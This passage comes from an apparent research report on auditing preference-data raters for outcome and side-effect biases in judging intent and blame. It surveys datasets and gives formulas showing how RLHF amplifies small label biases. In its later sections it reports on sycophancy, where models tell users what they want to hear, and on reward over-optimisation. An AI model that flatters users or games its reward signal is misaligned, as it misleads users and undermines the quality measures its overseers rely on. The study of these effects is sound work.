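The regression's predictions differ widely between groups when characteristics are combined. For men who are first-generation immigrants, belong to a religious community and have young children, it predicts that 71.2% will call the harm intentional and 42.9% will call the help intentional. For native women in managerial positions with no religious affiliation, it predicts 96.6% for the harm and 1.3% for the help. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to conclude much about the second group. Overall, personal characteristics explained very little. The regression fitted the answers about as well without them, because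 the answers depended almost entirely on which story a person had read.

### How many raters the test needs

A much smaller sample is enough to show that a pool has a large gap. Let b be the share of raters who call the bad side effect intentional, g the share who call the good one intentional, and n the number of raters who read each version. The gap is b − g, and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another, is

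√( b(1 − b)/n + g(1 − g)/n ).

Suppose that 100 raters read each version, 200 in all, and answer as the Germans did, so that b is 0.905 and g is 0.075. The gap is 83 points, with a standard error of √(0.00086 + 0.00069), or 3.9 points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, so the true gap probably lies between 75 and 91 points.

Comparing two groups of raters is much harder. Suppose the gap is 83 points among raters in one country and 73 in another, where 85.5% call the bad effect intentional and 12.5% the good one. The uncertainty in the 10-point difference between the gaps combines the uncertainty in all four percentages. With 100 raters per version in each country, the standard error of that difference is 6.2 points, and the 95% interval extends 12 points either way, which is more than the difference itself. The auditor would detect the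 difference only about 36% of the time.

Researchers usually aim to detect a real difference at least 80% of the time. This requires a standard error no larger than the difference divided by 2.8, or about 3.6 points here. The auditor would need about 305 raters per version in each country, or 1,220 in all, six times as many as for the overall gap. For a difference of 5 points, close to the estimate for men and women in Germany, the total rises to about 4,400. The German sample was half that size, which helps explain why its result for gender is so uncertain.

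These numbers assume that each rater judges one story. Giving each rater several is cheaper, but ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people, because that person may be generally quick or slow to see intent. An analysis that ignores this can mistake the habits of a few individuals for a difference between groups. Maurer and colleagues avoided this mistake by giving each rater and each item its own baseline. In the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings, they found no effect of any demographic characteristic on its own, although an earlier analysis of the same data had found several. They think the baselines for individual raters may explain the difference.

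An audit needs many stories as well as many raters. If the auditor uses only three stories, adding raters will give a precise answer about those three and little information about others. With 24 stories, the auditor can estimate the gap even for a single rater, who reads the bad version of 12 and the good version of the other 12. This estimate is rough, with an interval of about 22 points either way, but it is good enough to identify a rater who has no gap.

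### Whether raters' backgrounds predict their labels

If certain kinds of people had much larger asymmetries in how they judge blame and intent, an auditor could learn something from a list of who worked on a dataset. Apart from the German survey, there is little evidence that they do, but researchers have studied for years whether toxicity and safety labels differ between kinds of raters.

Sap and colleagues, in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), found that conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. In one of their two studies, 641 people rated 15 posts, and in the other, 173 people rated about 600 posts (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, 2023). Santy and colleagues (2023) looked at social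 acceptability as well as toxicity. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), Santy and colleagues found that datasets and models agreed most with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

Groups are easiest to compare when everyone has rated the same items. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of age group and ethnicity. All of them rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Removing 19 raters for careless work left 104 judgements of every conversation, compared with the three to five that most projects collect.

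In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, but only 36% of the 25 White raters did. They chose this conversation as an illustration, and with so few raters, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 to 61 percentage points. Their main analysis, of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, showed that ethnicity and gender mattered in combination, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines the same data for items on which raters split into opposing camps, and identifies ethnicity as the characteristic most strongly linked to such splits.

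Groups of raters can differ greatly in their odds of applying a label and still largely agree. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that the odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for White raters, and less than half as high for Latino raters as for White raters. Yet differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in the labels. If a White rater has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, odds 5.5 times as high raise the chance to 85%. If the White rater's chance is 1%, the same increase in odds raises it only to about 5%. A large difference in odds therefore changes few labels when most tweets are clear cases.

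Studies of model responses have mixed results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive than White participants did. These percentages probably refer to odds, since the analysis models the odds of a higher rating. If so, a man would have about a 45% chance of rating a response above a given toxicity score when a woman had a 50% chance.

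*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports the choices of 550 raters, who picked the preferable of two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. They favoured actions showing a given trait at consistent rates across all the demographic groups recorded. This task was closer to judging blame than rating toxicity is, because it concerned how someone should behave. Demographic differences in toxicity ratings seem to be greatest when a text concerns the rater's own group, as homophobic comments do for gay raters. A story about street furniture or a blown fuse concerns no such group, so demographic differences in blame may well be smaller.

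Preference datasets now record much more about their raters, but groups of raters can be hard to compare when they discuss different topics. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries on Prolific and linked each person's ratings to a detailed profile. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. They chose their own topics, and different groups tended to choose somewhat different ones. If older participants gave lower scores, they might have had stricter standards or asked harder questions. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so they were freer to follow their own values than raters who are given guidelines.

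A pool's composition can also be lopsided. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. In India, 69% of the raters were men, compared with 54% in a balanced subset of the data. If men and women differed in how readily they blame, the full dataset and the subset would give different results.

Even where groups of raters differ on average, a rater's group may be a poor guide to how that person labels a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how a given rater would label a given text. They combined five datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters in the United States, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender,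 race and education, or an identification number.

For raters whose other labels the model had already seen, demographic details improved the predictions somewhat, but the rater's identification number improved them far more. Neither helped noticeably with new raters. Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the demographic details had helped mainly with people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. The model had used the combination to identify each person and had learned how that person tended to label. There was little sign that it had learned anything about women or graduates in general.

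*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), which concerns people who judge everyday conduct, cites an analysis of eight datasets in which characteristics such as age, income and politics explained only a limited part of the differences between raters. Maurer and colleagues found that combinations mattered more than single characteristics. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. When they split the raters of another dataset into two similar groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both. The only characteristic that had an effect by itself in both groups was a moral attitude, the importance a person gives to protecting vulnerable people from harm.

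In the German survey, the gap was 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, but most people in both groups called the harm intentional and the help unintentional. Knowing that someone was an immigrant would therefore not change the best guess about her answer. The difference could still matter for a dataset, because a pool made up entirely of one group would produce a different average.

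Demographic records are thus a poor substitute for testing the raters. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, several datasets record age, gender, ethnicity and education, and a few add personality traits or attitudes. A company that gives its raters ten matched pairs when they join, and stores the answers under the same anonymous number as their labels, will learn more about how they judge blame than it could from any of those fields.

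One test may not be enough, since the same person can judge differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to distressing material could change what raters reward, and that the change could affect a whole team working under the same conditions. They have a plan for testing this but no results yet. Even so, the auditor can easily check for such a change by holding back half of the stories and giving them to the same raters after some months of work.

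## Looking for the asymmetries in existing datasets

Many developers train on public datasets whose raters finished work years ago. An auditor can no longer test those raters, so the labels are the only evidence left. Some of these datasets contain direct judgements of intent or blame. Preference datasets usually contain only a choice or a score, so the auditor has to infer the judgements.

### Datasets with explicit judgements

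Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether the writer of a social media post had meant to offend. The possible answers were yes, probably, probably not and no. Three workers judged each of 44,671 posts, and pairs of workers agreed about intent 75% of the time. The workers also judged whether the post could offend anyone, and sometimes answered the two questions differently. For example, a post complaining that Korean artists' names are hard to pronounce has the labels "offensive" and "not meant to offend".

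According to Hugging Face's *Social Bias Frames* page, each judgement in the released files comes with the worker's coded ID number, age, gender, race and politics. An auditor can therefore follow each worker across many posts and find out which workers are quick to see intent. The files have 147,139 rows for about 134,000 judgements, probably because a worker who wrote down several stereotypes for one post takes up several rows, so the auditor should count each worker only once per post.

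The auditor cannot use these labels to measure an intent gap, because workers did not have to say whether the writer of a pleasant post had meant to please. The auditor can still check whether, among workers who read the same post, those who found it offensive were more likely to see intent. Even a strong link would not show which judgement the workers formed first. They also answered the question about offence before the one about intent, which may have strengthened the link.

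Users of a Reddit forum describe something they have done, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,766 of these stories with 626,714 verdicts from other users, who could blame the poster, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Half of the stories have eight verdicts or more. The dataset gives only the total for each verdict on a story, so an auditor cannot follow individual voters.

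The verdicts concern blame, and the stories differ in many ways at once. *Scruples* does mark whether each event happened or was only planned, and a plan has no outcome yet. Harsher verdicts on finished events would fit the outcome effect, but another explanation is that people who ask beforehand may be more considerate than people who ask afterwards.

A second part of *Scruples* consists of pairs of short actions taken from the titles of the stories. For each pair, five workers on Mechanical Turk chose the less ethical action. All five thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Some of the actions are omissions, such as not offering to pick up a friend. Lourie and colleagues paired the actions at random, so omissions and acts were compared with similar actions on average. If workers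 chose the omissions less often, that would fit omission bias, but the omissions might also have done less harm.

For *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), workers wrote 12,000 stories instead of judging them. Each story gives one person an aim and two ways of pursuing it, one that keeps a social norm and one that breaks it, each with a consequence. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on her leash and she flops down exhausted at home, or lets her off it and she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. James did not want the dog to jump on anyone, but the dataset does not include a judgement of whether he caused it intentionally.

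Workers were told to write direct and plausible consequences for the actions in the stories, and they tended to give good actions good consequences and bad actions bad ones. Emelin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell good actions from bad. On stories whose norms were unlike those in its training data, it was right 84% of the time from the action alone and 98–99% of the time when also given the consequence. The researchers suggest that the pattern is mostly true to life, but a model trained on these stories will get few examples of people behaving well and having things turn out badly.

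Two smaller collections contain direct questions about intent. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, count 46 of them among the 187 stories in the causal judgement part of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tests for language models. Each question has a single answer that reflects the consensus in earlier experiments, so the dataset doesn't record how large the majority was.

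*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) collected 20 ratings of intention for each of 80 stories. Raters saw more intention when the harm was a means to the person's goal than when it was a side effect, and more when the harm was avoidable. Whether the person acted or failed to act made no clear difference to the ratings. Since every story involves harm, these ratings can't be used to measure an intent gap either.

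Several of these datasets draw on the same material. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, surveys 45 datasets and traces most of them to *Scruples*, ETHICS and Social-Chem-101. The norms in *Moral Stories*, for instance, come from Social-Chem-101. All three source datasets rely mainly on Reddit and paid online workers. An auditor who finds the same asymmetry in several datasets may therefore be observing the same people's habits more than once.

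### Estimating the effect of each factor in MoCa

Stories from psychology experiments are better for separating the causes of a judgment, because their writers changed one or a few features at a time. For MoCa, Nie and colleagues took 144 stories about causes from 20 papers and 62 moral dilemmas from another four. They used Prolific to collect 25 new yes-or-no answers per story on whether someone or something had caused the outcome, or whether an act was morally permissible. They kept no personal details about the participants.

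Two annotators marked each causal story for factors that psychologists had found to matter. These included whether an event was abnormal, whether the person knew that she was breaking a norm, and whether she acted or failed to act. The moral dilemmas already had marks from the original papers, for instance for whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The effect of a factor is then a difference between two averages:

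effect = share of yes answers in stories with the factor − share of yes answers in stories without it.

People said yes about 25 percentage points more often when the event in question was abnormal than when it was normal.

This difference is the effect of abnormality only if the two groups of stories are otherwise alike. If the people in the abnormal stories also knew more often that they were breaking a norm, some of the 25 points would be due to that knowledge. Nie and colleagues argue that drawing stories from many papers should make the factors nearly random, but accept that their selection may have biased the estimates. They also tried to choose pairs of stories that had produced significantly different answers in the original experiments, so the factors probably have larger effects in MoCa than they would in ordinary stories.

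MoCa has no questions about whether someone acted intentionally, so its method will be more useful to an auditor than its answers. The auditor can mark the items in another dataset for the same factors and compare the labels. A language model can do some of the marking, but Nie and colleagues found that one version of GPT-3.5 correctly distinguished means from side effects only 57.9% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.5%. Newer models will probably do better. Hernández-Conde and Vicente found that people also confuse the two, so several people should check a sample of the marks.

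### What preference datasets record

HH-RLHF is a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had raters talk to a model that offered two responses at each turn. In one task, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and chose the more harmful response, so an auditor has to check whether a label marks the better response or the more harmful one. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), one worker labelled each pair.

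Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which left room for the raters' own views on blame. But the harmlessness task is a poor place to look for their views on users' intent, because the raters made up the harmful requests themselves and didn't have to guess what the user wanted.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains 166,800 comparisons. For some, raters chose the more helpful response and the less harmful one separately, and for others they made a single choice that weighed the two. More than 28 people did the work together with an AI system, so a label may partly reflect a model's judgement. The dataset also grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe, based on how far the harm spreads and what it would take to repair. Because this rule ties the grade to the damage, a grade that rises with the damage is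 not evidence of an outcome effect, and an auditor should look for one in the comparisons instead.

For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored each response on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness instead of choosing between responses. The dataset has 37,120 scored samples. Most prompts have several responses, so an auditor can make pairs by treating the higher-scoring response as preferred.

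An auditor can learn more from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, because three to five people judged each pair and each gave a reason in one or two sentences. The auditor can search these reasons for phrases such as "on purpose" or "his fault". But *HelpSteer3-Preference* leaves out pairs on which even the three closest raters differed by more than two points, and the overall label for each remaining pair averages only the three closest ratings. If raters disagreed about intent in a pair, the pair may be missing, or its label may not show the disagreement.

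None of these preference datasets appears to include rater IDs, so an auditor who wants to compare raters would have to ask the developers for them.

### A test for preference data

The auditor can still look for an asymmetry in the choices as a whole. The first step is to find prompts in which someone's action has a good or bad result, and in which one response says that he intended the result while the other does not. Call the response that assigns intent A. The auditor marks each result as good or bad and fits a logistic regression, which predicts the odds that A wins:

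ln(odds that A wins) = a + b × bad,

where "bad" is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one. The number a measures how much raters favour A when the outcome is good, and b measures how much a bad outcome changes this. If b is zero, the outcome makes no difference.

The coefficient b is an interaction term because it measures how the effect of assigning intent depends on the outcome. The outcome needs no separate term because both responses answer the same prompt. Anything a bad outcome adds to both scores cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one from the other.

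The counts in this table are invented.

| Outcome in the prompt | A chosen | Other response chosen | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Good | 70 | 130 | 35% |

The odds that A wins are 120/80, or 1.5, after a bad outcome and 70/130, or 0.54, after a good one. Therefore a = ln(0.54) = −0.62 and b = ln(1.5) − ln(0.54) = 1.02. A bad outcome multiplies the odds by e^1.02, or about 2.8. The standard error of b is

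√(1/120 + 1/80 + 1/70 + 1/130) = 0.21,

so the 95% interval for b runs from 0.62 to 1.43. In these invented data, raters clearly favour the response that assigns intent more when the outcome is bad.

Smaller asymmetries take more pairs to detect. If raters chose A 55% of the time after bad outcomes and 45% after good ones, the auditor would need about 400 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a large dataset may not contain enough, because few prompts concern someone's conduct and the two responses will often agree about intent.

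The same regression works for blame if A is the response that blames someone. The auditor should fit it separately, because raters can blame a person for a result without thinking he intended it.

### Other explanations for the same counts

A positive b could arise without any bias, because bad outcomes often come with bad intent. For example, one user may describe a furious flatmate who threw a vase and broke it, and another may describe an accident that turned out well. Raters may be right to prefer the response that assigns intent in the first case and the one that doesn't in the second.

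The next table divides the same invented pairs by whether the person in the prompt wanted the result. Each cell gives the number of pairs in which raters chose A.

| | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted the result | 96 of 120 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| He did not want the result | 24 of 80 (30%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| All pairs | 120 of 200 (60%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The outcome makes no difference within either of the first two rows. The overall gap of 25 points exists only because the person wanted the result more often when it was bad. If the auditor adds "wanted the result" to the regression, b falls to zero.

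This correction depends on knowing what the person wanted. The people who mark the prompts for intention may share the raters' bias and read more intention into a story because it ends badly. The auditor can reduce this risk by hiding the ending from them, but in some prompts the ending is the only evidence of what the person wanted.

After a bad outcome, the response that assigns intent may also be longer, or warmer towards a user who has been hurt, or it may tell her what she wants to hear, that the other person did it on purpose. A rater who chose it for any of these reasons would increase b without having any view about intent. The auditor can score both responses for length, warmth and agreement with the user, and add the differences to the regression.

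Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, provides a precedent for this kind of analysis. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label the responses in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF for a list of features, including whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from these features. With the other features held fixed, raters were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs.

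*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) uses a language model to search raters' written reasons for 24 factors taken from Sharma and colleagues. The search found that 1.4% of the reasons mentioned a factor related to sycophancy, 5.9% mentioned style, and 90.1% mentioned qualities close to those that raters had to judge, such as correctness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* attributes this to the instructions it gave raters. But people do not always know or admit why they prefer something. Few raters would write that they chose an answer because it flattered the user, or because the story's bad ending had made them angry. Regression can detect such influences even when raters don't mention them.

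Both analyses are precedents for the method, but neither tested for blame or intent, so they provide no direct evidence of the asymmetries. It is an open question whether HH-RLHF or any similar dataset contains these asymmetries.

### Changing only the outcome

A regression can correct only for differences that the auditor has thought of and marked. Editing the outcome and collecting new labels is a safer way to deal with the rest.

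Suppose a user writes that her neighbour cut back the hedge between their gardens to get more light on his patio. He knew this would change the view from her kitchen and did not care. In one version of her message she now sees his bins, and in the other she sees the sea. One possible response is "He meant to change your view," and another is "He wanted more light, and your view changed as a result." Both responses fit both versions without changes, so their tone and length cannot explain any difference between the versions in which response raters prefer.

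As in a test of raters, the auditor writes many such prompts and randomly gives each rater one version of each. The same formula for b applies, but the neighbour's aim is now the same in both groups.

The edit for the side-effect effect changes both what the neighbour foresaw and what happened, while the edit for the outcome effect changes only what happened. For example, the neighbour might know in both versions that one hedge in ten dies when cut back so hard, but the hedge lives in one version and dies in the other.

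The auditor has to rewrite the outcome carefully so that it still fits the story. Emelin and colleagues tried just swapping the consequences of the two actions in each story. On stories with unfamiliar norms, a classifier that saw the whole context could tell swapped consequences from original ones about 95% of the time. Raters might also notice such mismatches and choose a response because of them. Fränken and colleagues avoided many accidental differences by assembling each story from parts and changing only the parts under test.

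Language models can also do the editing if people check the results. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used one to rewrite 2,939 stories from the Reddit forum while keeping the central conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited stories and agreed that all of them kept the conflict, and 94% passed every check. Changing the narrator's point of view altered the verdicts of the models under test 24.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits. Human raters may react less strongly, but an editor should still keep the narrator's voice the same when changing the outcome.

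The new raters may judge differently from the people who labelled the original dataset. If b is large in the old labels and close to zero in the new ones, bad intent or differences in tone may have produced the original result, or the new raters may not have the bias. To help decide between these explanations, the auditor can mix some of the original, unedited pairs into the new work and calculate b for them as well. If b is still large for these pairs, the new raters make the same choices as the old ones, and the difference must come from the editing.

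## How a bias in the labels becomes a bias in the model

The usual method of preference training can turn a small bias in the labels into a very large one in the model. An auditor might therefore be wrong to dismiss a finding that raters choose condemning answers 60% of the time when 50% would be fair. The standard formulas show how large the model's bias can become if training works as intended.

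### From labels to rewards

Suppose a prompt describes someone whose action turned out badly. Response A condemns him and response B does not. Suppose also that raters care about the quality of a response, q, but that condemning the person after a bad outcome adds a fixed amount b to its appeal. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q(A) − q(B) + b)).

If the two responses are equally good and b is 0.4, raters split 60/40. If raters are indifferent after good outcomes, b is also the coefficient an auditor would estimate by regression from preference data.

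The developer sees only the choices and fits a single score to each response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce the raters' probabilities exactly if any set of scores can. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of preference training.) To predict a 60/40 split, the reward model has to score A 0.4 higher than B. The fitted reward is therefore q + b for a condemning response and q for any other. More labels make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but do not bring it closer to zero.

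Developers often check a reward model by testing how well it predicts labels they held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this check cannot reveal a bias if the same raters supplied the held-back labels. A reward model without the bias would do worse on the test.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared labels with what models learned from them, using features of style such as lists and jargon. When only one of two responses in the training data contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. In matched pairs, models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. The higher figure does not by itself show that the models amplified the bias, because it counts only which response scored higher, not by how much. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% exactly would score lists 0.64 higher, and so would prefer the list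 in every pair of equal quality. People who judged the matched pairs also liked lists about as much as the reward models did.

The results for jargon are more worrying. In the training data, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues varied the jargon and tried to keep everything else the same, reward models' choices differed from those of most human judges in more than half of the pairs, and favored jargon much more than people's choices did. The models may have learned to reward jargon because it often accompanied something else that raters valued.

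The same could happen with intent. Even if raters assign intent more often after bad outcomes only because the people in those prompts more often wanted the result, a reward model could still learn the simpler rule that bad outcomes are intentional and apply it to accidents. An auditor who finds that b does not come from rater bias therefore still has to test the model.

### From rewards to answers

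When the language model trains on these rewards, the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution to this problem: the best model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two responses, this means that

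new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

If A and B are equally good, their rewards differ only by b, so training multiplies the odds of the favored response over the other by e^(b/β). With b = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^4, or about 55. A model that began with a 50/50 split between the two responses ends with a 98/2 split. Direct Preference Optimization aims for the same solution.

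Dividing by 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. The model then favours A as strongly as a panel of ten raters would if only unanimous verdicts counted. Each rater leans only slightly towards A, but the panel would reach about 55 unanimous verdicts for A for every one for B.

The formula also holds for whole groups of responses, as long as quality varies in the same way within each group. The table shows the final share of condemning responses when b is 0.4, for three penalties that Xiao and colleagues used in their experiments.

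| Starting share | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 36% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

The model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split only if β is 1 and the model started at 50/50. Without any penalty, it would always give the response with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues point out that even a 51/49 split among raters would then eliminate the less popular response. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) argues that this loss of variety comes from the objective itself, so a different training algorithm would not prevent it.

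An intent gap can grow in the same way. In the invented counts from the earlier regression example, raters chose the response that assigns intent 60% of the time after bad outcomes and 35% after good ones. A model that started at 50/50 in both cases and trained with β = 0.1 would assign intent 98% of the time after bad outcomes and 0.2% after good ones. The gap would grow from 25 points in the labels to 98 in the model.

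In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of biased labels on models. They used questions that tempt people into reasoning errors, such as judging two things together more probable than one of them alone, and made the labels favour the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained on these labels in the ordinary way preferred biased answers significantly more often than models trained with less weight on suspect labels. This supports the claim that biased labels cause bias in models, though the researchers chose the size of the bias and did not study blame.

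### Over-optimising the reward

Developers use a penalty because a reward model is an imperfect guide to quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe synthetic experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a larger "gold" reward model stood in for the true standard. As training went on, the ordinary reward model's score kept rising after the gold model's score had begun to fall. This is called reward over-optimisation, and Rafailov and colleagues later found it in direct methods too.

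A bias towards condemnation can cause training to raise the average reward while lowering the average quality. If the condemning response has a quality score 0.3 below that of the fairer one, raters without the bias would choose the fairer response 57% of the time. But a bias of b = 0.4 makes the condemning response's reward 0.1 higher than the fairer one's. With β = 0.1, a model that began at 50/50 would give the condemning response 73% of the time after training.

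### Why instruction data behave differently

A model trained on instruction data learns to give the example answers a high probability, rather than to maximise a reward. It does this best when its probabilities match how often each kind of answer appears in the examples. If 60% of the example answers to a kind of question condemn the person, a model that imitates them perfectly will condemn the person 60% of the time.

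In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested whether real models approach this ideal. They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys and measured the chance that two answers to the same question would match. Before fine-tuning, this chance was typically 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level for three of the models. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. With too few, a model can give answers that are too uniform or too varied. Skobelev and colleagues contrast this kind of fine-tuning with preference training, where more data do not remove the distortion.

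An auditor who wants to know whether a model has copied a bias must compare the share of each answer, because the rate at which two answers match does not show which one the model favours. Two answers match 52% of the time whether the split is 60/40 or 40/60.

Models in everyday use may not imitate raters perfectly. If a developer sets a model always to give its most probable answer, a 60/40 split on a question about intent with a one-word answer becomes 100/0. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that even when models should have chosen evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls produced the same one. It attributes this to training after the base stage, which for many models includes training on both instruction and preference data.

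The source of the examples also matters. If they come from a model that has already shifted from a 60/40 split to 98/2, a perfect imitator will learn the 98/2 split, even though it never trained on a preference label.

### What decides the direction of the change

So far, every condemning response has gained the same amount. In practice, some are measured and others abusive, and raters may like the measured ones and hate the abusive ones. Shapira and colleagues worked out what determines the direction of the change in such cases. They studied sycophancy, but their central result applies to any behaviour that a response either shows or does not.

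Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that condemn. Let M₁ be the average of e^(reward/β) among those responses, M₀ the average among the others, and Z the average among all responses. Then

change in the share = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z.

In the example with b = 0.4 and β = 0.1, p is 0.5, M₁ is 54.6, M₀ is 1 and Z is 27.8. The change is 0.48, which takes the share from 50% to 98%. Condemnation becomes more common whenever M₁ is greater than M₀. Shapira and colleagues express this as a covariance: training increases a behaviour if, among the starting model's responses, the behaviour tends to go with high values of e^(reward/β). (They write β for the inverse of the penalty, so their formulas contain β where these have 1/β.)

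When the penalty is very strong, it is enough that condemning responses have a higher reward on average. If the reward model fits perfectly, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters prefer a condemning response to one that doesn't condemn. An auditor can estimate this average from the labels, using only pairs in which one response condemns and the other doesn't.

Condemning responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of condemning responses are measured in tone and beat the alternative 60% of the time, while the other 10% are abusive and win 1% of the time. Condemning responses then win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than the alternative's. Very weak training would therefore make condemnation slightly rarer.

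At ordinary penalties, the same labels have the opposite effect. The share of condemning responses rises from 50% to 57% with β = 1, and to 98% with β = 0.1, because the model learns to avoid abusive condemnations and write more of the measured ones. The average reward would mislead an auditor here. Shapira and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a few excellent responses without the behaviour make it rarer once training is strong enough. Calculating M₁ and M₀ at the penalty the developer used is safer than relying on the average reward.

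The average reward did predict the direction of change in their experiments. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him, and public reward models scored them. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Some of this difference may come from style, because the model had different instructions for each set and may have sounded more encouraging when it agreed.

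Shapira and colleagues then used a method called best-of-N, in which another model wrote several answers to each question and they kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. Best-of-N can magnify even a tiny bias. If half of a model's answers condemn, and those score slightly higher but are otherwise equal to the rest, the best of six will condemn whenever at least one of the six does, which happens 98% of the time. An auditor could repeat the experiment for intent by scoring responses that do and do not call a side effect intentional, in matched harmful and helpful stories.

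Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest deduction from the reward that would stop training from increasing the behaviour. In their simplest example, with two equally good responses, the deduction is 0.4, equal to the bias. The behaviour would stay as common as it was before training, so any bias the model already had would remain. The method needs a reliable way to detect the behaviour during training, and they have not tested it on a trained model.

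### What can weaken the effect

The 98/2 result assumes that the reward model fits the labels exactly, that training reaches the best possible solution, and that the two kinds of response are otherwise equal. None of these is quite true in practice.

A reward model has limited capacity and must score many kinds of text, so it may capture only part of the bias. Shapira and colleagues show that if all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, condemning responses will still have a higher average reward as long as the predictions are off by less than 6.4 percentage points on average. With larger errors, the bias may disappear.

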